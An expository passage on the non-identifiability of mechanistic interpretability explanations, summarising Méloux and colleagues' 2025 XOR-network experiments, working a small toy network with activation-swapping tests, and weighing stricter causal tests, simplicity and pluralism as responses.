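These checks assume that a network has one right explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example is a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

They first ran every possible part of the network by itself and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total. Next, they started from two algorithms for XOR and, for each one, searched for groups of neurons that could be carrying out the algorithm's steps. They required that swapping activations between inputs always have the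 effect that the algorithm predicted. They found 159 ways to match steps to neurons that passed this test, including some for each algorithm.

A simpler invented network shows how one set of activations can support several readings. With inputs a and b, let

p = q = ReLU(a + b), r = ReLU(a + b − 1), y = 0.8p + 0.2q − 2r,

and let the answer be 1 when y is above 0.5. Neurons p and q are identical. Each is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If any activation above 0 counts as "true", such a neuron is an OR. If only 2 counts, it is an AND. Neuron r is active only when both inputs are 1, so it is an AND.

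| Label for p | Label for q | Proposed algorithm | Right on all four inputs | Right after every swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | AND | p and not q | Yes | No |
| AND | OR | q and not p | Yes | No |
| OR | OR | p and not r | Yes | Yes |

Swapping activations rules out the first two readings. Under the first, copying q from the input (1, 1) into a run on (1, 0) should change the answer to 0, but y becomes 1.2 and the answer stays at 1. Copying p in the same way rules out the second. This leaves only the third of these readings, but in the XOR network that Méloux and colleagues trained, 159 placements passed a test of this kind.

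As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Language models are far larger but also perform far more tasks, so the experiments don't show which effect would be stronger in them. In a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

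The totals overstate how much the explanations conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. But a network may contain two working copies of an algorithm, and then both circuits are real and a full account would include both. Their circuit test can't detect this, because it checks only whether a circuit works by itself, not whether the behaviour disappears without it. Redundancy explains less convincingly why two different algorithms both passed the swapping test.

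One response is to demand stricter causal tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to justify leaving out any component. Parameter decomposition similarly requires that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination. Stricter tests help less if researchers allow very flexible ways of matching neurons to variables. In the causal-variable track, adding nonlinear functions to distributed alignment search raised its score for continents in Llama from 75 to 83. Arad and colleagues, citing Sutter and colleagues (2025), warn that such flexible methods can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't contain.

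Another option is to choose the simplest explanation that passes. In these experiments, simplicity did not narrow the choice to one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues question whether an entirely different algorithm should be rejected because it uses one more neuron. Preferring small circuits also favours explanations that omit redundant copies, even when the network uses them.

Researchers could instead accept several explanations, as physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. An explanation would then be good enough if it predicted the model's behaviour or helped someone control it. This is reasonable when the explanations agree about the effect of every change that someone might want to make. The three readings in the table all predict the network's ordinary answers, but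 they disagree about the effects of some changes, and someone who used the first to edit q would get the wrong result.
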